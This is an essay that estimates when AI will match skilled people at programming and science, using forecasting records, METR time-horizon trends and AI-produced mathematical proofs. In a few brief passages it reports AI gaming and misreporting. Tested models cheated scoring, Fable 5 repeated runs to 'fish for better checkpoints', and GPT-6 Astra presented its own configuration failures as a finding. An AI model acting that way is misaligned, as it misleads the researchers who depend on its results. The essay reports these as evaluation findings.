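None of these groups has a record on general AI itself, but many have one on smaller questions. The AI Digest survey asked at the start of 2025 for forecasts of the end of that year. Epoch AI compared the median answers with what happened:

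| Question | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
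| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good. Two were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. Some forecasters underestimated Cybench because they thought companies would hesitate to publish scores that made their models look dangerous. (A new OpenAI model, o3, had already pushed some of the starting scores up, to 24% on FrontierMath for example, so the forecasters who knew about it had less far to look ahead.)

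The revenue forecast was too low and had the largest error in dollars. The starting figure was out of date, but that explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling the true starting figure of about $6.4 billion gives only $19 billion. Revenue grew nearly fivefold. The forecast for public concern, by contrast, was about three times too high.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the danger from its models in several areas. The median probabilities were 60% for hacking, 65% for acting independently, and 30% for helping to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. These medians have a Brier score of (0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) / 3, or 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three related questions are too few to show that the forecasters were unskilled,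 but they did better at extending benchmark trends than at predicting how a company would judge its own products.

Benjamin Todd, who wrote the original version of 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, gives a broader review in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He reports that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most over the previous 18 months. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and not by much. What they said would happen in six months typically took between six and eighteen months.

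Todd includes his own forecasting mistakes. As a member of the LEAP panel in August 2025, he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, but the score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year before then.

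LEAP's forecasts of AI's time horizon quickly went out of date. The time horizon is how long skilled people take to do the programming tasks that AI can complete at a given success rate. When the spring 2026 survey opened, the record at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, a new measurement put an Anthropic model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd had forecast six hours for the end of the year, which seemed on track in October.

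The largest errors were in mathematics. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a major unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these seven problems in 2000. Todd dates the first solution by AI to September 2026, less than two years after the survey, when OpenAI announced a solution to the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November.

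LEAP's experts were closer. In 2025 their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or help to solve one, by 2040. A quarter of them said 81% or more, and another quarter 30% or less. Judged against the 2040 deadline, the median forecast was respectable, with a Brier score of 0.16. Spread evenly over the fifteen years, though, it implies only about a 5% chance by September 2026, when the Navier–Stokes solution appeared. Todd had given 7% for an even later deadline, December 2027, because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having a new idea.

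Forecasts of AI's effect on the wider economy were more accurate. Most forecasters expected no large effect on jobs or GDP by now, and there hasn't been one. Revenue again beat the forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning at a rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may turn out too high. The scenario *AI 2027*, which many readers in 2025 thought far too aggressive, was too low on revenue, but Todd says events overall have moved at 70% to 90% of the speed it described.

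### Whether the record carries over to general AI

The misses in Todd's review have a common cause, so they don't prove that every expert date for AGI is too late. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd says that many of his forecasts were halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow, treating a rise from 2% to 4% as small when it is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who guessed wrong about the trend would have been too low on mathematics, programming and time horizons together, so what looks like ten failures is perhaps two or three independent ones.

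Among the 421 respondents in Epoch AI's data, those who expected human-level AI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later. The two groups were about equally accurate, and the slight advantage of those with later dates was small enough to be chance. If benchmark scores were a good guide to the arrival of general AI, the first group should have been more accurate in a year of fast progress. In terms of Bayes' rule, the 2025 benchmark results have a likelihood ratio close to 1 between the two groups' views, so they give a non-specialist almost no reason to prefer either.

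People who agree about benchmarks can still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027* whose median was then about 2031, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is several decades away. Much of their disagreement is about what a high score means. RE-Bench has tidy tasks with quick feedback, so a model can beat human experts on it and still be poor at real AI research, which involves millions of lines of code and many jobs running at once.

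The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Epoch AI quotes, says models are becoming more impressive as fast as people who expect general AI early predict, but more useful only as fast as people who expect it late predict. The forecasts of jobs and GDP fit this well, but revenue doesn't, because customers were paying for AI far sooner than even the optimists had expected.

The forecasting record is more relevant to predicting when AI will be able to do programming and science than to predicting when it will be able to do every occupation. Programming benchmarks measure part of a programmer's work, and proving a famous conjecture is scientific research, whatever it implies about accounting or law. Experts whose forecasts for such a proof were off by thirty years probably misunderstood what makes research hard for AI, and that misunderstanding would also have affected their dates for human-level AI.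 The error is strongest as evidence about mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and weaker as evidence about biology.

Some evidence also suggests that the experts have adjusted too little. In the summer of 2025, and again nine months later, LEAP asked its members to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on Nate Silver's ten-level scale, which puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, while the superforecasters' rose almost twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89. By spring 2026, the superforecasters also expected AI to manage eight-hour programming tasks with an 80% success rate by 2028, while the experts said 2030. Superforecasters are therefore no longer always the more cautious group.

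A reader can adjust for the experts' record by shortening their timelines. If AGI takes two thirds as long as the LEAP experts think, the chance they gave for spring 2042 applies to December 2036, and the 16% becomes about 24%. If it takes half as long, the chance is about 34%. The experts' errors on benchmarks would justify at least the smaller correction if they carried over fully to AGI forecasts. Epoch AI's comparison of the two groups suggests that they carry over only in part, so an estimate between 16% and 25% seems more defensible than 34%.

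Those percentages are for software that may cost five times as much as a person to run. If the desktop requirement adds five years, as recent cost trends suggest, such software would have to exist by the end of 2031 to reach a desktop by the end of 2036. The experts' uncorrected forecasts then give about 8%, and cutting the wait by a third gives about 12%. Both figures are probably too low for the narrower target of programming and science, which AI should reach sooner. The LEAP answers aren't enough to estimate how much sooner, because the institute asked for a date only for the whole range of desk work.

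## Extending a trend: how long a programming task AI can finish

The time horizon, which the LEAP panel's experts underestimated, also lets a non-specialist make her own forecast. She can draw a line through the results published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and work out when it reaches tasks long enough to cover a programmer's job. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project calls this the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI, and people often share METR's chart as a sign that AI will soon replace office workers in general. But nearly all the tasks behind the chart involve software, so it is mainly evidence about the programming condition.

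### From timed tasks to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has clear instructions and a result that a program can check. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeed. (If two people take 1 hour and 4 hours, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours.)

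An AI model then attempts each task six times, using tools for writing and running code. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated the scoring. Next, METR fits a curve to the results, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. It is a logistic curve, which one can write as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes people a time *t*, and *b* sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* = *h*, the chance is 1/2, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the point at which (*t*/*h*)^*b* = 1/4. For example, if *h* is 12 hours and *b* is 1, the 80% horizon is 3 hours.

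On the same curve, the model is 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 7 minutes. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores a simpler assumption, that AI has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. This gives a similar figure of about 10 minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short.

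The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI runs. AI usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than people. At a 50% horizon, the chance of success still varies from task to task. GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, solved about a third of the tasks near that length every time, failed another third every time, and was inconsistent on the rest. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as one-hour tasks rather than one long task, because a thousand people could do them at once.

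### The trend since 2019

In 2019 OpenAI's GPT-2 had a 50% horizon of about two seconds. METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, uses 228 tasks and gives the figures below for models released from 2023 to 2025. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Cotra, who now works at METR. That result made the forecast she had published two months earlier look much too low.

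| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

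The estimated doubling time depends on the year in which the trend line starts. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling about every seven months from 2019. In its January update, METR left that figure almost unchanged, at 196 days, but found a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. In the summer of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt had estimated about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*.

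The latest measurement is from 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues extended the test with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Faisal (*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

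### Extending the line to a work-year

A natural target is a work-year, which *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, sets at 2,000 hours. The number of doublings still needed is

log₂(target ÷ current horizon)

The record at 80% success in May 2026 was 3 hours and 6 minutes, or 3.1 hours. The target of 2,000 hours is about 645 times as long, or about 9.3 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, AI would reach the target after 37 months, in mid-2029. If each takes seven months, AI would reach it after 65 months, in late 2031.

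The November measurement gives earlier dates. A 40-hour week has to double 5.6 times to reach a work-year, which would happen in mid-2028 if each doubling takes 3.6 months and in early 2030 if each takes seven. But the 40-hour figure is probably the 50% horizon, which METR usually reports first. If the 80% horizon is about a quarter as long, it needs two more doublings, which moves the dates to early 2029 and spring 2031, close to those from the May figure.

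All of these dates fall years before December 2036. Starting from May's 3.1 hours, the trend would reach the target after that date only if the doubling time averaged more than 13.6 months, about twice the slowest estimate in use. Small disputes about the rate therefore hardly matter for a ten-year forecast, and it matters much more whether the length of programming tasks is a good measure of progress toward general AI.

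### How wide the error bars are

METR has little data on long tasks. The January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them, and the other times were estimates. The newest models also solve nearly everything in that set, which makes it hard to tell a very good model from a slightly better one. METR therefore calls measurements above 16 hours on those tasks unreliable. The tasks added in November include longer ones, but according to Faisal, their human times are mostly estimates too.

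The estimates also depend on choices in the analysis. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had raised recent models' 50% horizons. The correction cut some of them by 20%. In an independent reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how errors in the human times would affect the results. An error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

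An error in the estimated task length shifts the forecast date only modestly. The top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 12 times the bottom, or 3.6 doublings. That gap amounts to 15 months if each doubling takes four months, and just over two years if each takes seven. A 2.3-fold error shifts the date by five to eight months.

A wrong slope would throw the forecast off more, and there is some reason to suspect the slope is wrong. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. AI made the easier increase between GPT-4 and early 2025, so part of the rapid growth in those years was less impressive than it looked.

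The horizon has grown just as fast since then, though. It rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, and that whole rise is above the easy stretch. This is 2.4 doublings in nine months, or one every 3.7 months.

### Whether any horizon equals human ability

No single horizon marks the point at which AI matches a skilled programmer. METR measures a task's length by how long it took the people who completed it, so someone who could finish every task in the set would have a horizon with no upper limit. Some of METR's contractors gave up, submitted wrong answers or ran out of time, and the published human times exclude those attempts. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for these failures raises the AI horizons by 28% to 47%, because the published times understate how hard the tasks were for people.

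A second adjustment makes AI look less capable. METR's contractors start each task with almost no background, like new employees. Suppose a programmer who knows a project well could do in 10 hours a task that takes a contractor 40. To match her on work that takes her a year, AI would need a horizon of four work-years as METR measures it. That is two more doublings than a horizon of one work-year, or another 8 to 14 months.

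The work-year is also a demanding target in one respect, because few programmers are given a year-long task that nobody can divide. Much of their work is assignments lasting from an hour to a few weeks. A horizon of one month, about 167 hours, might cover most of these, and it is only two doublings beyond a work week. But the success rate matters as much as the length, because an employee who failed at one in five assignments, often without noticing, would need constant supervision.

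*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues more broadly that no known scale measures AI ability in equal steps, the way Celsius measures temperature. Doubling the horizon might be a large gain in ability at one task length and a small one at another, so a straight line on METR's chart shows a regular trend in the scores but not necessarily in the underlying skill.

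### Clean test tasks and real projects

METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do eight hours of a professional's normal work. Its test tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, while real jobs involve colleagues, half-stated requirements and results that no program can score. Kwa and colleagues found that AI did worse on the messier tasks in their set, and METR later found that AI did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests did.

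Data from inside AI companies suggest the difference is very large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI with estimates based on METR's chart. At 80% success, the horizon on real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The METR-based estimates for the same models were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

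According to further OpenAI figures in Udinmwen (2026), *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference. The first figure implies a 50% horizon of roughly two or three hours on real work, compared with about 40 hours on METR's tasks. So the gap is also wide at 50% success, though perhaps only half as wide as at 80%.

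OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company has built an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim and the figures above can both be true, though they seem to conflict. A system may finish some tasks that take a person several days and still fail one in five of those that take a quarter of an hour, particularly if the long tasks have clear instructions and the short ones don't.

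Naam's ratios need some caution. He didn't have METR measurements for the models, so he estimated their horizons from their scores on an index of many benchmarks, and an error in that conversion would change the ratios. He also discusses the objection that some of the tasks employees assign may be impossible. If 15% of them were, AI would have to solve 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, so its 80% horizon would be very short even if it were quite reliable on the possible ones.

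Even if the 16-minute figure is right, it delays the date less than one might expect. The table shows how each starting point affects the date, assuming that the horizon on real work doubles as fast as on test tasks.

| Starting point | Doublings to 2,000 hours | At four months each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A work week, probably at 50% success (November 2026) | 5.6 | Autumn 2028 | Early 2030 |
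| 3 hours 6 minutes at 80% success (May 2026) | 9.3 | Mid-2029 | Late 2031 |
| 16 minutes at 80% success on OpenAI's own work (October 2026) | 12.9 | Early 2031 | Spring 2034 |

Starting from 16 minutes, the trend line reaches a work-year by December 2036 as long as the doubling time stays under about nine and a half months. Naam's more serious claim is that the doubling time may be longer than that. He finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implied. Four months at one company is too short a period to establish a growth rate, and his comparison again relies on converted scores. But if the slower growth continues, the programming condition could easily remain unmet in 2036.

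Real work might plausibly lag because of how companies train models. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so companies can train models by rewarding correct ones. A computer can check much of programming, but not decisions about what to build or whether a design will cause trouble in two years. In METR's November tests, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's staff to use, and the staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 came close, rated "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it.

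### Whether the trend will bend

The trend has steepened so far, and it may steepen again. If AI ever matches people on software tasks of every length, its horizon on METR's scale will be infinite. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so growth would have to speed up first. AI could also accelerate its own development. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic is already about twice as fast as in the past.

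The main argument for a slowdown is that computing budgets limit how fast companies can expand training. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that task length has recently grown about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and attributes the change to reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards correct answers. Companies could expand this stage very quickly while it used a small part of their computing budgets, but once it uses a large part, it can grow only as fast as the budgets do. The post therefore expected slower growth to return in 2026 or 2027. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when task length was still doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. 80,000 Hours argues that budgets may also grow more slowly from around 2030.

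A single pessimistic calculation can include most of these worries. If the horizon is 16 minutes in October 2026 and doubles every seven months, the old rate, it reaches about 38 hours at the end of 2030. If it then doubles only once a year, it reaches 2,000 hours in the autumn of 2036, just before the deadline. With a doubling only every two years, it would be about 300 hours, or nearly two months of work, in December 2036. AI would miss the deadline by a wide margin only if its progress on real programming were slow from now on or stopped early in the 2030s.

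### What programmers produced in 2026

Benchmarks with stricter marking give a better idea of how far AI has to go. For one such test, FrontierCode, the coding company Cognition recruited more than twenty maintainers of open-source projects, the people who decide whether a proposed change goes into a project. They wrote tasks for the test and spent over 40 hours on each, according to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the AI's code must pass hidden tests and meet a list of requirements the maintainer wrote, such as leaving other features intact and following the project's conventions.

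On the harder FrontierCode 2.0, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result Anthropic listed in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). The score would be easier to interpret if we knew how skilled programmers new to the same projects would do, since maintainers reject plenty of human work too. If scores rise as fast as they did on the easier SWE-bench Verified in 2025, a model will soon beat 49.1%.

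AI has also changed how much programmers produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is good evidence that the extra code worked, but weaker evidence that the firm got twice as much done, because developers told to raise a count can split their work into smaller changes.

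Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured software releases, which are closer to a finished product. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads did not keep pace.

A simple model shows how both numbers could be right. Suppose writing code is a share *s* of the work behind a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. Releases then speed up by a factor of

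1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/2.8)

and this equals 1.3 when *s* is about 36%. On those assumptions, even instant, free code would raise releases by only 56%, because people would still spend the same time on planning, testing, review and agreeing what users need. General AI would have to take over much of that remaining work, and neither METR's original tasks nor FrontierCode covers more than a part of it.

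Better models are reducing the human share of the work, at least on some tasks. In METR's pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training program run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which came out about four months later. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of their own time to match what the others achieved in eight. But the experiment covered only one task, which had a measurable result, and people still directed the work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own research, and none did the work as well as it expects of employees.

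### The programming condition alone

The loose reading requires software to write code on request as well as a typical professional. The best models arguably already do this when the request is clear, so a probability of 95% or more by December 2036 is easy to defend.

The strict reading covers the whole job, and its probability depends mostly on whether the length of task AI can finish on real projects keeps doubling about every nine months or faster. Someone who finds this 80% likely might give AI a 95% chance of matching skilled programmers if it happens and 40% if it doesn't. Her total is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 84%. A sceptic impressed by Naam's data might use 60%, 90% and 25%, which gives 64%. These inputs are judgements, but a total much below 60% requires either a sharp slowdown soon or a part of programming that stays out of reach for ten years despite what AI can already do.

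Both totals are far above the 16% to 25% that the LEAP answers suggest for nearly all desk work by the same date. The figures are compatible only if AI masters programming well before occupations such as law and accounting. That is plausible, since code is unusually easy to check and AI companies have put much effort into it. Both totals are for AI running in a data centre, however much the work costs.

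## AI in science: proofs of open problems and open-ended research

General AI must also match skilled people at science. METR's chart is little help here because nearly all its tasks involve software. The other evidence is very uneven. In the autumn of 2026, AI solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations, but the best models still failed research assignments like those Epoch AI gives its staff.

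### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

A prime number, such as 7 or 13, has no divisors except 1 and itself. Primes become rarer among larger numbers, but irregularly. Mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many there are up to any number *x*, and the Riemann hypothesis limits the error in that estimate. Strictly, as Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, explains, it is a statement about the zeta function, which encodes the primes. Apart from one simple family, every point where this function equals zero lies on a single line, made up of the complex numbers whose real part is 1/2. One consequence, for every *x* above 2,657, is

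|π(*x*) − li(*x*)| < √*x* · ln *x* / (8π)

where π(*x*) is the true number of primes up to *x*, li(*x*) is the estimate, and the π on the right is the usual 3.14. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the estimate can miss that number by at most 1.1 million.

Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who announced the proof on 20 November, had been interested in the problem since his student days. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that, by his account, he started the search in a simpler setting, then steered it towards another in which he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The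 proof is strong evidence that AI can contribute ideas to the hardest mathematics, but weaker evidence that it can run a research project alone, because a person chose the problem and set the direction.

Few people expected it, even in the summer. In August, Anthropic announced that an unreleased Claude model had failed to prove the hypothesis but had proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, up from the previous best of 41.6%. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes the company as not expecting those techniques to lead to a full proof. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution than it had been a week before. Both statements may have been right about the August techniques, but anyone who took them as a forecast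 was wrong within about three months.

### How a computer checked it

Alpöge released a four-page note instead of a paper, along with about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Reading the code at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days.

Nobody has to read the whole proof, because a small program called the kernel checks that every step in a Lean proof follows by fixed rules from basic axioms or earlier steps. If any step is invalid, the proof fails. People still have to confirm that the final statement means what Riemann meant and that the code doesn't add an extra assumption, but that takes far less reading. The kernel could have a bug, so it helps to run other checkers too. According to Radar Digital's *Claude and the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), more than 175,000 modules of the code passed, including in two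 independent verifiers. The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, endorsed the proof the day after the announcement.

A 76,000-line version appeared on 25 November, short enough to read in under three days at the same speed. Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions and an extension to a family of related functions in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Still, News Made Clear's *Lean community backs Anthropic mathematician’s Riemann hypothesis proof* (2026) points out that explaining the argument is a separate challenge. Mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true, partly because the reason often helps with the next problem.

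### Other proofs and FrontierMath

People seem to have had a smaller part in solving the invariant subspace problem. It concerns linear operators, which are transformations such as rotations and stretches. In three-dimensional space, every linear operator keeps at least one line in place, as a rotation does with its axis. For decades nobody knew whether something similar holds in infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the setting for quantum mechanics. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, with a counterexample, an operator that keeps no closed subspace in place except zero and the entire space. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026), an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer checks.

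In October, OpenAI released an AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined, which is half of another Millennium problem. By mid-November, a committee of physicists appointed by OpenAI had affirmed the Lean version, but the 1,147-page written proof had not been released (Linford, *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, 2026). The committee accepted the result but said the proof gave too little credit to the earlier human work it relied on (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, November 2026).

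Benchmark scores rose just as fast. Tier 4, the hardest level of FrontierMath, consists of research-level problems whose answers a program can check. The best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026). Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, a result the newsletter Latent Space also reports. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning its scores can no longer be used to tell which leading model is better.

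### Why mathematics moved first

A dependable automatic check helps AI in two ways. Companies can reward correct answers in training, as they do with code, without paying mathematicians to mark them. After training, the model can attempt one problem thousands of times and discard the failures. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *N* attempts succeeds is

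1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right, 3,000 independent attempts have a 95% chance of including at least one that is right. Without a checker, the attempts would be nearly worthless, because about three would be right and nobody would know which. Claude's August work on the zeta function went roughly this way. All 650 ideas from its first session failed, and in a second session about 60 copies of the model searched for a route that worked.

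Other kinds of research have slower and less reliable checks:

| Product of the research | What checks it | Typical wait | Main weakness of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Lean | Minutes to hours | The statement may not mean what people intended |
| Program | Automatic tests | Minutes | Tests miss some faults |
| New way to train AI | Training runs | Hours to days | Scores vary by luck |
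| Designed protein | Laboratory test | Days to weeks | A protein that works in a dish may fail in the body |
| Choice of research question | Later research | Years | Nobody sees what the rejected questions would have led to |

A good checker is not enough. Lean could have checked a proof of the Riemann hypothesis years earlier, but no model could produce one. Searching became worthwhile only after better models raised *p* from practically zero.

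### When the check is slow or noisy

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether AI could make a discovery in machine learning, where researchers check an idea by training a model. They asked two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a method for the later stages of training, and gave each 3,000 hours of graphics processor time. They compared the results with a method from a recent paper, unknown to both models, in which an AI learns from its own mistakes. After adjusting for slower training, they found that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain, and it seemed to have copied the useful part from earlier work. Fable 5 achieved no real gain.

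Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs, which let luck raise their scores. If a useless method's score typically varies by 1 point between runs, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points too high on average. Fable 5 described its own repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Proofs checked in Lean don't have this problem, because Lean rejects an invalid proof however often someone submits it.

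Newer models had probably seen the paper in training but still fell short of its result, so both coming up with an idea and carrying it out were difficult. The test covered only one discovery, though, and Owen and Bye say recent models do far better than those from a year earlier.

In biology, using AI to generate candidates and then testing them has begun to work. OpenAI had GPT-6.2, a general-purpose model, design the shapes of proteins meant to attach to particular targets, which is often an early step towards a drug. *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab* (Linford, 2026) reports that a laboratory made and tested 322 of the proteins, and 35 of them, about 11%, attached. If every design had the same independent chance, a batch of 20 would contain at least one success about 90% of the time. Targets differ in difficulty, and attaching to one is a long way from curing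 a disease, but most scientists would be happy to test 20 candidates to get one that works.

### Research that only people can grade

Much scientific work cannot be checked automatically, so Epoch AI tested models on its own work. In October it gave six models 11 tasks, including designing research and writing short reports. Each model got its own workspace, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff marked the results by the requirements they would apply to a colleague's work.

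The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes one of Astra's failures that is particularly worrying for science. Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their word budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A human researcher could easily set the budget too low, but a good one would investigate why a fifth of the runs returned nothing.

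When Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models reached a contractor's standard at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, however, Hong found that models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had difficulty identifying the key findings. They also rated their own output above better human work. This last fault is serious because producing many drafts helps little if the model can't identify the best one.

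A score of 82% is also further from acceptable work than it sounds. If a task has 20 requirements and a model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each, it will meet all 20 only about 2% of the time. It would need a chance of nearly 97% on each to have an even chance of meeting them all. Real mistakes tend to cluster, so more tasks would pass than this calculation suggests. The averages also understate progress, because Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try.

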